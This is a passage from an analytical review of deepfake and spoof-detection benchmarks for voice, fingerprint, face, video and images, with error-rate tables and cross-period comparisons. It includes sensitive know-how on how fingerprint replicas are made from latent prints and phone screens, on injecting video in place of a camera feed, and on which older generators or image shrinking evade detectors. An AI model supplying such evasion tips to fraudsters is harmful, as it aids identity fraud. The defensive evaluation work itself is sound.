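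| T45 | 14.33% | 2.59% | Yes |
| T27 | 26.17% | 3.42% | Yes |
| T23 | 20.13% | 4.16% | Yes |
| T13 | 14.75% | 4.50% | Yes |
| T06 | 28.41% | 5.02% | Yes |
| T47 | 9.18% | 9.18% | No |

The five teams with self-supervised models cut their EERs by a factor of three to eight. T47 had a better closed detector than any of them, but its EER stayed where it was, and it dropped from second place in the closed ranking to 26th in the open one. A good pretrained model evidently helped more than whatever made T47's detector better, though the five teams may also have put more work into their open entries.

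Some of this gain may not be real. A speech model may have been trained on the same recordings that the attackers used to make the fakes, which would give the detector an unfair advantage. For this reason, the organizers banned models trained on one large collection and removed speakers from the test who appeared in another. But Wang and colleagues admit that such overlap is becoming difficult to avoid, and that in practice attackers and defenders will probably use the same public data, which would make the open condition the more realistic of the two. One of the test attacks was also built on self-supervised speech representations.

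MaryTTS, the attack that teams had struggled to detect in 2015, returned, and in the closed condition it was the hardest of those the organizers singled out for analysis. Two modern generators that clone a voice from a short sample were the easiest. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks, and the hardest was a ready-made version of YourTTS, a neural voice cloner. The closed training data contained eight attacks, all neural, so training on them would do little to teach a detector what badly joined recordings sound like. A model trained on an enormous amount of continuous speech may detect the joins easily. That may not be the full explanation, but an attack's difficulty depends on what the detector has learned as well as on how advanced the attack is, so a fraudster facing an unknown detector might do well to try an older method.

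**Adversarial attacks.** Seven of the 16 attacks were ordinary fakes passed through a filter designed to cause errors. Malafide, a filter that targets the detector, substantially raised the weighted error score of typical closed entries when it was added to a synthesizer's output. Malacopula, which targets speaker verification, did less damage to detectors, as one would expect. The closed winner was an exception and did better on two of the attacks that used Malacopula. In the open condition, the filtered fakes were still somewhat harder to detect than the rest, but the gap was much smaller. The attackers had tuned the fakes against older kinds of detector, so the contest doesn't show how well self-supervised detectors resist a filter made for them.

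**Neural codecs.** A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission, and a neural codec does this with neural networks like the encoder and decoder in VALL-E. The organizers passed some genuine and some fake recordings through a neural codec called Encodec, which was the hardest form of compression for detectors in both the closed and open conditions. A detector that accepted everything would have a weighted cost of 1. On the Encodec recordings, the closed winner scored 0.35 and the next best closed entry 0.55, while the three best open entries all scored below 0.2.

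Neural codecs leave traces in genuine voices that resemble those in fakes. Lopez and colleagues encountered this problem when a detector trained on older data had an EER of 19% on the ASVspoof 5 test. The detector was almost perfect on every attack, but it made errors on genuine recordings that had been compressed, sometimes extremely. Training on ASVspoof 5's own data reduced the EER to 7.7%. Adding examples of Encodec barely helped, but adding noise, echo and other distortions reduced it to 3.6%, better than any single (uncombined) system in the contest. If phone and meeting software adopts neural codecs, a detector that looks for traces of a neural network will find them in everyone's speech. Wang and colleagues think the definition of a spoof may therefore have to change.

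A second track tested detection together with speaker verification, which is closer to the field's original problem. The organizers' verification software had an EER of about 5% against ordinary impostors and a much higher one against fakes. Its weighted cost was 0.69 with no detector, 0.28 with the best closed entry and 0.08 with the best open entry.

### Contests in Mandarin, noise and song

A separate series, Audio Deep Synthesis Detection (ADD), began in 2022 with Mandarin speech. For one task, the organizers added background noise and music to otherwise good fakes. King reports that the best EERs on these were above 20%, and that only three of the 42 teams beat the strongest baseline. Another task used genuine recordings with part of the speech replaced, and the best EERs were below 5%. In the 2023 contest, which had about 50 entries, teams had to find the fake portion of a recording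 and identify the generator that had produced a fake.

ADD also had a task in which teams made fakes. This addresses a weakness of most contests, where the attacks stay fixed while defenders work on them for months.

More recent events include SAFE, a 2025 contest in audio forensics, and a session on tracing fakes to their source at that year's Interspeech conference. All the ASVspoof contests so far have been in English, and for future rounds Wang and colleagues want more languages, more varied recordings and possibly a ranking that penalizes bad calibration. They also worry that the leading detectors have become very similar and that this line of development may be reaching a bottleneck.

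Contests can only measure performance on the tracks that teams choose to enter. A 2024 contest on fake singing had one track with clean, controlled samples and another with samples from websites. According to King, 77 teams entered the first track and none entered the second.

### Why the results do not make a trend line

The best equal error rate in the ASVspoof series was 1.2% in 2015. In ASVspoof 5, it was 2.6% in the open condition and 8.6% in the closed condition. These figures can't establish whether detectors have lost ground, or how quickly, because almost everything about the test changed in between.

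| Contest | Attacks | Genuine speech | Main ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten methods of synthesis and conversion | 106 speakers, semi-anechoic chamber | EER averaged over attacks |
| 2017 | Replay | 42 speakers, phones and tablets | EER with one threshold for all attacks |
| 2019 | Synthesis, conversion and simulated replay | About 100 speakers, studio | Tandem cost |
| 2021 | Similar types, plus phone lines and compression | Mostly studio | Tandem cost where speaker verification was involved |
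| ASVspoof 5 | Synthesis, conversion and adversarial filters, plus neural codecs | Almost 2,000 speakers, own equipment | Weighted cost |

The permitted training data also changed. The table above, which lists teams that entered both conditions, shows that this alone can change an EER by a factor of eight.

Holding either the test or the detector fixed is more informative. Detectors have improved on the same test. The smaller XLS-R detector that Lopez and colleagues trained on 2019 data had an EER of 0.43% on the 2015 recordings, about a third of the 2015 winner's. Part of that gain may come from familiarity, since the 2019 training data included fakes made with MaryTTS, which was also used in 2015. Both sets of recordings are also clean studio speech, and leading ASVspoof 5 entries trained on audiobooks did far worse on the 2015 data. The tests have also become much harder for a given detector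 design. Designs that were competitive in earlier contests had EERs of about 30% on ASVspoof 5.

The tests have become harder since 2015, only partly because the fakes improved. Recent voice cloners were among the easiest attacks for closed entries in ASVspoof 5 to detect, while a synthesizer from the first contest was the hardest. Detection was also harder in real rooms in 2019, with background noise and music in ADD, and when genuine voices were compressed in ASVspoof 5. None of these conditions required the attacker to have a better generator. Much of the added difficulty seems to come from including the imperfections of ordinary recordings, which the first contest excluded by using speech recorded in a quiet room.

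## What do fingerprint, face and video tests show since 2009?

The University of Cagliari in Italy and Clarkson University in the United States started the Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) in 2009. It has taken place every two years since and is the longest-running series of spoof detection tests. Tests of face and video detectors began later and differ more from one another, so they are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of a trend.

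### How to fake a finger

The best fingerprint replicas need the owner's help. The owner presses a finger into silicone, and the forger fills the mold with latex, gelatin or glue, which peels off once it has set. Criminals can rarely get this help, but they can start from a latent print, the mark a finger leaves on a smooth surface. The forger photographs or scans the mark, cleans up the picture on a computer, prints the negative on a transparent sheet and pours the same kind of material over it.

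Most LivDet contestants submit software that analyzes only the image from a fingerprint scanner. It gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and the organizers count anything below 50 as fake. Because they fix this threshold in advance, the results, unlike an equal error rate, also reflect a detector's calibration.

### Nine editions of one contest

The table gives the error of the best entry in each edition. For the first three editions, the error is the average of the missed-fake and false-alarm rates given in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2016). For later editions, it is the share of images the entry misclassified.

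| Edition | Scanners | New in the test | Best entry's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Three | Gelatin, silicone and Play-Doh fakes | 9.3% |
| 2011 | Four | Latex, wood glue and a silicone called Ecoflex | 18.3% |
| 2013 | Four | Fakes from latent prints on two scanners | 6.5% |
| 2015 | Four | Some materials absent from the training data | 4.5% |
| 2017 | Three | All the fakes in unseen materials | 4.8% |
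| 2019 | Same models as 2017 | Mixtures of materials | 3.8% |
| 2021 | Two | Fakes made from prints on phone screens | 6.2% |
| 2023 | Four, two of them undisclosed | No training fakes for the undisclosed scanners | 2.5% |
| 2025 | Two, plus a separate track for phone cameras | No training data supplied at all | 11.0% |

Error rates in fingerprint tests mostly fell up to 2019. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, averaged the results of the three best entries in each edition and found that false alarms fell from 22% in 2009 to 4% in 2019, and missed fakes from 12% to 5%. The contest became harder over the same period, so detectors probably improved more than the fall in error rates shows. The 2015 winner, from New York University, used a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, and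 most entries soon did the same. However, the most accurate entry in 2019 relied on features that its developers had designed by hand.

The rise in 2011 and the fall in 2013 were due in large part to the quality of the fakes. In 2011, the organizers made all of them with the help of the people whose fingerprints they copied, and the average entrant's error was about 30% on two of the scanners. In 2013, they used latent prints for those scanners, and the average error fell to 7% on one and 12% on the other. The contestants had also changed, but Ghiani and colleagues think the cruder fakes were probably the main reason for the fall.

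Chance also affected the results. On another scanner in 2013, entrants did unusually badly at recognizing genuine fingers. When the organizers tried their own software on the same data, its equal error rate was 41%. They then divided the volunteers at random between training and test 1,000 times, and the average error rate was about 10%. The original division of a few dozen people had been unlucky, and it changed the error rate by more than the difference between most pairs of editions in the table.

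The 2025 figure is the hardest to compare with the rest. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) had only three entries on the ordinary scanners, and each team had to find its own training data. The most accurate detector missed 16% of the fakes. When its developers combined it with software that matches fingerprints to their owners, the combined system rejected 99.7% of genuine attempts, which made it unusable. A competing detector with almost the same accuracy missed 27% of fakes but rejected only 19% of genuine attempts.

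### Unfamiliar materials, methods and scanners

In 2015, for the first time, the organizers left some of the test materials out of the training data. Ghiani and colleagues compared the results at a threshold where each detector wrongly rejected 1% of genuine fingers. At that threshold, the winner missed 16% of fakes made from familiar materials and 25% of those made from unfamiliar ones on one scanner. Across all four scanners, it missed fakes made from unfamiliar materials 1.5 to 1.9 times as often.

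From 2017 to 2023, the organizers tested entries only on materials absent from the training data they supplied. Even so, Mura, Orrù and colleagues (2018), in *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017*, report a best accuracy of 95.25% in 2017. A new material seems to reduce accuracy less when it closely resembles one in the training data. Almost every entry caught nearly all the liquid Ecoflex fakes, perhaps because the training data included ordinary Ecoflex. Gelatin was much harder, and on one scanner the winner missed 17% of the gelatin fakes. Some volunteers appeared in both the training and test data that year, which also helped the contestants.

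The 2021 edition suggests that detectors miss more fakes when their training data leave out a whole family of materials. Contestants had examples in latex and silicone but none in glue. Three entries from the University of Naples missed 3% to 5% of the fakes on a scanner where every test material was a silicone. On the other scanner, where the materials included glue and a glue-like mixture, they missed 23% to 32%. The scanner may account for part of the gap, but Micheletto and colleagues found that the two gluey materials were the hardest to detect.

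The 2021 competition also included fakes made by a new method, ScreenSpoof, in which the forger photographs the prints that people leave on their phone screens in ordinary use. Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2020), in *Are spoofs from latent fingerprints a real threat*, had already tried it on three winning detectors from 2019, and performance dropped sharply on one scanner. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, report that the Naples entry that best detected conventional fakes missed about 80% of the ScreenSpoof fakes. This result contradicted a finding from eight years earlier that latent prints make poor fakes.

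The top three entries in 2021 missed an average of 27% of fakes, up from 5% in 2019, according to the organizers' review. This comparison somewhat overstates the setback, because the 27% comes from only one of that year's two challenges. The best entry in the other, from the Chinese company Megvii, missed about 11%.

Two years later the winner, from Peking University, missed less than 1% of ScreenSpoof fakes on the scanners it knew, though it had trained only on fakes made by the older method. On one of those scanners it did worse with conventional fakes, missing 7%, and the organizers couldn't explain why. Micheletto, Casula and colleagues (2023), in *LivDet2023*, also kept two of the scanners secret and supplied only genuine prints from them. The average entry missed 15% of fakes on the known scanners and 40% on the secret ones. Three entries missed nearly every fake on one of the secret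 scanners but still had an accuracy of 60% there, because they also accepted the genuine fingers.

ScreenSpoof fakes were hard to detect again in 2025. The entry with the best balance of errors missed about 7% of conventional fakes but 48% of ScreenSpoof ones, even though its developers had trained it on data from the 2021 and 2023 contests. One good result against a method evidently doesn't mean that detectors in general can reliably catch fakes made with it.

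LivDet has also tested complete scanners, which can measure more than the image. In 2013 one of them detected every fake and wrongly rejected only 1.4% of genuine fingers, better than any software entry that year. The scanner tested in 2015 detected yellow and white Play-Doh and could not capture brown or black Play-Doh, but it accepted almost every pink or lime green fake, even though its developers had known that Play-Doh would be in the test. It missed 11% of the fakes made from recipes the developers had seen and only 1% of those made from new recipes, whereas detectors usually miss more of the fakes made from new recipes.

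### From printed photos to injected video

The simplest attack on a face recognition system is to hold a printed photo up to the camera. The system can counter this by asking for a blink or a turn of the head, but an attacker can then play a video on a screen. Glare, visible edges and the ripple pattern that appears when a camera films a grid of pixels can reveal the screen. A mask avoids these signs and has the depth that paper and screens lack, though its texture and edges may look wrong. An attacker can avoid all of these traces by injecting video, which means feeding it directly into the system in place of the camera's output.

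NIST published a test of defenses against presentation attacks in September 2023. It covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers, all "passive", meaning they judge ordinary images or video without asking the person to do anything. NIST tried nine kinds of attack, some meant to impersonate another person and others to hide the attacker's identity. Some developers' algorithms caught two or three kinds well, but none caught all nine. Combining algorithms from different developers reduced the errors, evidently because the algorithms made different mistakes.

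The US Department of Homeland Security tested more of the process in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, which began in 2023. It ran separate tests of whether products could spot a forged identity document, match a selfie to the document's photo, and tell a live person from a presentation attack. The department found large differences between products. Separate results are more useful to a buyer than a single overall score, because a bank that accepts forged documents gains little from an excellent face check.

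A product can do perfectly in such tests and still be open to injection. A remote face check works roughly as follows:

1. The camera turns the scene in front of it into a stream of frames.
2. The phone or computer passes the stream to the checking software.
3. The software looks for signs of a presentation attack and compares the face with the document.
4. The company accepts or rejects the customer.

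A presentation attack happens before the first step, and an injection attack happens at the second. Testers of presentation attacks hold hundreds of fakes up to a camera and count how many the product accepts. They don't tamper with the stream, so even if the product catches every fake, the test doesn't measure how well it resists injection attacks.

A deepfake detector at the third step closes only part of the gap, because an attacker can also inject a genuine recording of the victim, which contains no traces of AI generation. To stop that, the company has to verify that the stream is coming live from a real camera, or ask for something the recording doesn't contain.

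LivDet moved in the same direction in 2025, when the organizers made small changes to the pixels in images of fake fingers to push the detectors toward accepting them. They designed the changes against their own detector, without access to the ones in the contest. For one type of ScreenSpoof fake, the missed-fake rate of the best-balanced entry rose from 31% to 78%. Another entry did better on the altered images than on the originals, probably because it worked too differently from the organizers' detector for the changes to transfer. To use these exact images, a criminal would have to inject them behind the scanner.

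### FaceForensics++ and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Early research on deepfake video centered on FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019. A team of German and Italian researchers took 1,000 videos from YouTube and altered each with four methods, two that replaced the face and two that changed its expression. The best detector correctly classified about 99% of images from uncompressed video, about 96% after light compression and about 81% after heavy compression. Since websites routinely compress uploads, the 81% figure was arguably the most relevant to online video.

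The detectors in that test had trained on the same four methods. Facebook and its partners ran a harder test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. They filmed thousands of paid actors, produced more than 100,000 training clips, and attracted over 2,000 participants. During the contest, participants could test their detectors on a public set of videos. The organizers then ran the entries on a hidden set, which included internet videos and new footage of actors.

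The top score on the public set was 82.56%. The winner on the hidden set scored 65.18%, and the ranking changed considerably. The unfamiliar videos caused some of the gap. Another part probably arose because thousands of people adjusted their entries to the same public set, so the best score on it partly reflected luck. Entrants could not adjust to the hidden set, so its result is the better guide to performance on new material.

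Detectors now perform better on the challenge's data. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report an AUC of 0.947 for a system sold by their company, BitMind, versus 0.843 for a leading detector trained on FaceForensics++. But an AUC can't be compared with the 65.18% from 2020, and developers have had six years to study that kind of fake.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The fakes in both datasets came from researchers or their contractors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses media that had actually circulated. The team collected it through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit website where people could check suspicious media. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from September. The team also added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5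 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the set is probably harder to classify than a random sample of what circulates online.

Seven people labeled the items. They searched for the original source, consulted professional fact-checkers and looked for flaws such as lip movements that didn't match the sound. They discarded items they couldn't classify. For audio with no traceable source, they required both audible signs of fakery and the agreement of at least two commercial detectors. The commercial detectors' audio scores are therefore somewhat circular, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge.

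The researchers ran three open-source detectors for each medium, first as released and then after retraining them on 60% of the new data. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, none of which had been trained on the data.

| Medium | Open-source AUC on earlier tests | Open-source AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best AUC after retraining | Best commercial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
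| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over the three detectors. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their detailed results imply about 41% for video. These percentages understate the decline because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 has lost all its ability to tell real from fake. The open-source detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing on video and even more on audio and images.

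The best commercial models correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The video model missed 23% of fakes and the image model missed 29%, though the image model almost never labelled a genuine picture as fake.

Chandra and colleagues compare these results with human analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more because their labelers rarely disagreed. The comparison favors the humans, because the labelers could search the web for an item's origin while the detectors had only the file, and because labelers can agree and both be wrong.

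Before retraining, two of the video detectors did 21% worse on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Retraining reduced the gap to 5%. It helped less with videos in which only some of the faces were fake, since most detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout. Background music, which anyone can add to a recording, reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 18% and greatly increased the number of fakes they missed.

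### Results from 2025 and 2026

Better tuning closed part of the gap between open-source and commercial detectors. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) worked with one of the three open-source image detectors, which had scored 63% after retraining. They kept the basic approach but adjusted the training settings, and the detector scored 81%, one point below the best commercial model. The 63% was an especially low baseline because that version of the detector labeled every image as fake.

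On the same data, Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's April 2026 system had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, both slightly above the best commercial results from 2024. The video score is almost identical to that of the open-source detector Chandra and colleagues retrained, though they could test theirs on only 40% of the data. BitMind had two more years to learn about the generators of 2024, so this test of a newer detector on older fakes favors the defender.

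Miyachi and Uys tested their own product and reported a weakness in it. The system had an AUC of 0.822, but it caught only 24% of fake videos at a threshold that a large website might choose, where 1% of genuine videos caused a false alarm.

The same system's results vary widely across newer datasets. Its AUC was 0.991 on images from 21 generators and 0.918 on GenVidBench, a set of AI-generated videos. On the Sumsub benchmark, which tests modern face swaps, it scored 0.936 on the original images. Shrinking the images reduced this to 0.799, while running them through face enhancement software raised it to 0.996. A fraudster may therefore be more likely to evade detection by shrinking a fake than by enhancing it. Fewer than half of the open-source detectors previously tested on modern face swaps had an AUC above 0.60.

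BitMind continually retrains its detectors on new fakes, and later versions did better than earlier ones on recent generators. But its score on the real-world videos of 2024 was well below its score on GenVidBench. Messy, compressed and partly fake material is evidently still difficult even for detectors trained on recent data.

### What carries over from one medium to another

Fingerprint, face and video detectors, like voice detectors, do worse on kinds of fake they weren't trained on, but they tend to recover quickly once they are trained on examples. Casula and colleagues showed this for fingerprints in 2021 with a further experiment on the contest entries. They kept each detector's description of the images but trained a new, very simple classifier on prints from 11 of the 41 people in the test. One detector had classified 45% of the images correctly in a ScreenSpoof test. With the new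 classifier, it classified 97% correctly for the other 30 people. Its description of the images had already captured the relevant differences, but its original training hadn't linked them to fakes. The retrained detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 recovered similarly for audio and, in the best case, for video.

This makes the first weeks of a new method especially valuable to an attacker. It also means that even a modest number of the new fakes can help a defender a great deal. But bank and website operators don't automatically get labeled examples, because a successful fake looks to them like an ordinary customer.

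An unfamiliar device can also make a detector reject genuine fingers. In the phone track of LivDet 2025, the only detector entered was at least 95% accurate on images from two iPhones and a Samsung, all models that its developers had data for. On images from a Huawei phone that was new to it, the detector caught almost every fake but also rejected 93% of genuine fingers.

Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, blame many failures in practice on treating deepfake detection as a single problem. The contrast between fingerprints and video supports this view. A fingerprint detector usually receives a standard image from a known scanner, and the leading entries have misclassified between 2% and 11% of images since 2015. A detector for online video has to handle any camera, compression and subject, and the best commercial model in 2024 misclassified 22%. A manufacturer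 can also add a sensor to a fingerprint scanner, and a bank can change how its app captures a selfie, but a newsroom checking a video from the internet has to work with the file it was sent.

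## How quickly does a detector go out of date?

Cross-period tests are the natural way to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date, but they are easy to misread because sets of fakes from different years usually differ in much more than age.

### How to read a cross-period grid

Detector error rates can be arranged in a grid with a row for each year's detector and a column for each year's fakes. Each cell holds one detector's error rate on one year's fakes. The cells on the diagonal are same-period tests, because the detector and the fakes date from the same year. A row shows how one detector performs as the fakes get newer, which is what a bank experiences if it never updates. A column shows how different years' detectors perform on the same fakes, so it measures how much an update helps.

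The cells that pair a new detector with old fakes serve as a control. Fakes from 2015 should not be too advanced for a detector from 2024, so if it does badly on them, the speakers, microphones or faking methods are probably unfamiliar to it. An old detector tested on new fakes has the same problem, and the fakes may also be better. Subtracting the new detector's loss in performance on old fakes from the old detector's loss on new ones therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the fakes have improved. Retraining can fix unfamiliarity, but better fakes may leave a detector with fewer traces to find.

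In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute in London built the smallest possible grid, with two rows and two columns. They used DeepSpeak, a collection of genuine and fake videos of people talking to webcams, which came out in one version in 2024 and another in 2025. They trained the same design of detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions. The two test sets had no people or generators in common.

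| Detector trained on | Tested on 2024 version | Tested on 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | AUC 0.997, misses 1% of fakes | AUC 0.902, misses 36% |
| 2025 version | AUC 0.945, misses 2% | AUC 0.998, misses 1% |

The older detector's AUC is 0.096 below the newer one's on the 2025 fakes but 0.052 above it on the 2024 fakes. Aging can't explain the second gap, since the newer detector is the one that did worse, yet that gap is more than half as large as the first. The newer detector's errors on the 2024 test were mainly false alarms rather than missed fakes, as it caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 24% of the genuine videos.

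The remaining 0.045 may reflect better fakes, as Richings and colleagues think likely, but the 2025 version also contains a new kind of fake. About half of its fake test videos are "avatars", which a program animates from a single still picture, and the 2024 version has none. Some of the 2025 fakes come from an older program, the face swapper SimSwap, which dates from 2020.

The grid also shows why AUC is a poor guide for someone who has already set a threshold. While AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.902, the share of fakes missed at the detector's own threshold rose from 1% to 36%. An operator could move the threshold, but would need some of the new fakes to know where to put it.

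### Fakes of 2024 and the trouble with release years

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) made the largest comparison by date in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*. They reanalyzed another team's tests, which paired more than 160 sets of fake speech, each from a different generator, with nine sets of genuine speech. They focused on the best of three detectors, which was built on the speech model XLS-R. They took its EER for each pairing, then averaged these by the release year of the fakes and the setting of the genuine speech.

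The average equal error rate (EER) was low for fakes from 2019 and 2021 and modest for those from 2022, but it rose sharply for 2024 fakes in almost every setting. Detection was hardest in meetings, interviews and social media clips, and easiest in read speech. All three detectors did worse on the 2024 fakes, and results for that year also varied most between generators. Berisha and colleagues take the rise as support for a broader argument that developers can never collect enough data to cover every condition.

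This is a single row of the grid. Its great strength is that every set of fakes was tested against the same genuine recordings, so the rise can't be due to harder genuine speech in later years. But the fakes came from at least eight published collections, and a collection usually has one release date, so a change of year usually also changes who made the fakes, what text they used and how they processed the sound. One collection, LlamaPartialSpoof, contains partly fake recordings, which can be hard to detect however old the generator is.

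Comparing collections from the same year shows how much this matters. Wang and colleagues ran a detector trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data on many other collections. On two tasks from the 2022 ADD contest, its EERs were 34% and 14%. On two collections from 2024, its EER was 11% for ASVspoof 5 and 34% for Codecfake, which consists of neural-codec speech. These differences within a year are about as large as any one could expect between years. A sharp rise in 2024 could therefore come from the particular collections that appeared that year, and some of the fakes in the larger comparison were codec-based too. The rise may well be real, since it appears in nearly every setting, but it can't be converted into a rate of decay.

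The 2021 ASVspoof contest shows how much a change of data alone can raise a detector's error rate. For 42 days, the best deepfake detector's EER fell as its developers refined it on a preliminary set of recordings. On day 43 the organizers brought in the final test set, with new attacks and new kinds of compression, and the EER jumped above its first-day level, although the detector was only one day older. Berisha and colleagues rightly present this as another failure to generalize.

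### Old fakes, new detectors

After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues invited the five leading teams in the open condition to run their detectors on older data, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine recordings and 3,000 fakes. The four detectors had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5's own data, 10% to 12% on the 2015 data, and 16% to 27% on the 2019 data. On the 2021 data, their EERs were 13% to 26% for the phone-line set and 11% to 15% for the deepfake set.

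The teams also tested detectors on In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of 58 celebrities and politicians taken from social networks and streaming sites. One detector had an EER of 6.9%, the only result below 10% outside ASVspoof 5. The others ranged from 10% to 15%.

The leading detectors of 2024 made roughly two to six times as many errors on fakes that were three to nine years older than the contest, so newer fakes are evidently not always harder to detect. Errors also didn't rise steadily with the age of the fakes, since every team found the 2019 data harder than the 2015 data. These results all come from the control side of the grid, and they mean that detectors normally lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data, even when the fakes are obsolete.

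Wang and colleagues then trained one fairly simple detector on data from different contests and tested each version on 14 collections. The table shows the results on the ASVspoof tests and the average over all 14 collections.

| Trained on | 2019 test | 2021, phone lines | 2021, deepfakes | ASVspoof 5 test | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 data | 11.74% | 17.60% | 9.09% | 19.60% | 20.32% |
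| 2019 data | 6.35% | 8.86% | 4.58% | 10.86% | 17.04% |
| ASVspoof 5 data | 8.13% | 10.21% | 5.20% | 10.55% | 11.74% |

This part of the grid shows no sign that detectors aged between 2019 and 2024. The 2019 detector's EER (middle row) rose from 6.35% on the fakes of its own contest to 10.86% on those of ASVspoof 5, but the ASVspoof 5 test is harder. Even the detector trained on ASVspoof 5's own data (bottom row) had a higher EER on that test, 10.55%, than on the 2019 test, 8.13%. Compared with the 2019 training data, the newer data lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 by only 0.3 points, less than the 1.8 points by which it raised the EER on the 2019 test.

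The detector trained on 2015 data had almost twice the equal error rate (EER) of the other two on ASVspoof 5. Its training data predates the contests' use of neural speech, and that change in how people make fakes probably matters more than the age of the data.

The results differ in other columns. On In-the-Wild, newer training data helped: the detector trained on 2019 data had an EER of 10.7%, and the one trained on ASVspoof 5 data had an EER of 2.5%. On FakeOrReal, the oldest data produced the best detector, with an EER of 5.9% compared with 12.6% for the newest. Testing on any one of these collections would give a clear but misleading estimate of how fast detectors age.

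The simple detector also did better than the contest leaders on older fakes. Its EER was about three times theirs on ASVspoof 5, but only a third to a half of theirs on the 2019 data. The samples weren't identical, so these ratios are approximate. Still, the leaders seem to have gained some of their advantage by learning the peculiarities of one contest.

Design can matter as much as the age of the training data. AASIST, a neural network detector from 2022, had an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 contest data and 34.8% on In-the-Wild. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on the same 2019 data, using the output of four layers of XLS-R, and reached 4.9% on In-the-Wild. They had used In-the-Wild, among other collections, to help choose the layers, so that figure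 is probably a little low. But the choice of layers can hardly explain a sevenfold difference between two detectors with equally old training data.

### Speech generators of 2025

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran three published detectors on speech from three recent generators, Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS. Each generator read 4,000 lines of everyday dialogue. The detectors' equal error rates ranged from 7% to 36%. One detector had earlier achieved 0.82% on the 2021 phone-line data, but its error rates on the newer speech were between 9% and 23%.

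Singh and colleagues did not run the detectors on older fakes under the same conditions, so there is no control for the apparent rapid aging. Newer technology was also not consistently harder to detect. MeloTTS, the hardest generator for two of the three detectors, uses a design from 2021. Dia2, a two-billion-parameter system built for live dialogue, was the easiest for the same two. The third detector, based on Whisper, did best on MeloTTS and worst on Maya1.

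These error rates would be a serious problem for a bank whatever their cause. One of the detectors, if set to miss only 1% of the MeloTTS fakes, would reject 85% of genuine speech. The researchers work for UncovAI, which has its own detector, and they report that it is nearly perfect on all three generators.

### Image generators in order of release

Researchers who study images have gone further in arranging tests by date. Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, sorted 36 image generators released between 2017 and 2024 into nine groups of four. Their test proceeds as follows:

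1. Train a detector on the oldest group and test it on the next.
2. Add that next group to the training data and test the detector on the one after.
3. Continue in this way until the detector has met every group.

This procedure fills in the cells just beyond the diagonal by testing a regularly updated detector on the next generators to appear. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses the same procedure because ordinary tests on unfamiliar generators don't account for the order in which they were released.

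The best detector had an average AUC of 0.942 on the next group and classified 84% of that group's images correctly. Pellegrini and colleagues found two noticeable drops in performance. The larger came with the group containing the first versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2022 and early 2023, and the smaller came with four generators from the end of 2021 that used early forms of the same technology.

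In this test, a gap of almost two years between the training generators and the new ones did less harm than a gap of a few weeks. Before the smaller drop, the detectors had trained on generators released up to November 2021, and the four that caused the drop appeared that month and the next. Earlier in the test, detectors trained on generators from 2017 and 2018 showed no noticeable drop on a group released between March 2019 and November 2020. An earlier study of 14 generators also found that performance fell when the underlying architecture changed.

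An up-to-date detector can also have trouble with old generators, which fraudsters can still use. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's April 2026 system on the same 36 generators, and it had an AUC of 0.995. At its normal threshold, it caught all the images from DALL-E 3 (2023) and FLUX (2024), but it missed a third of those from CycleGAN (2017) and 59% of those from LaMa, a 2021 program that fills in part of a genuine picture.

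*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports results for five detectors, all trained on the same data, on 33 generators. It gives averages for all 33 and for the more recent ones, which readers can use to calculate separate averages for three periods.

| Detector | AUC on 12 generators up to June 2024 | AUC on 7 from later in 2024 | AUC on 14 after December 2024 |
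|---|---|---|---|
| FOX (the paper's own) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-Free | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| RINE | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| SPAI | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

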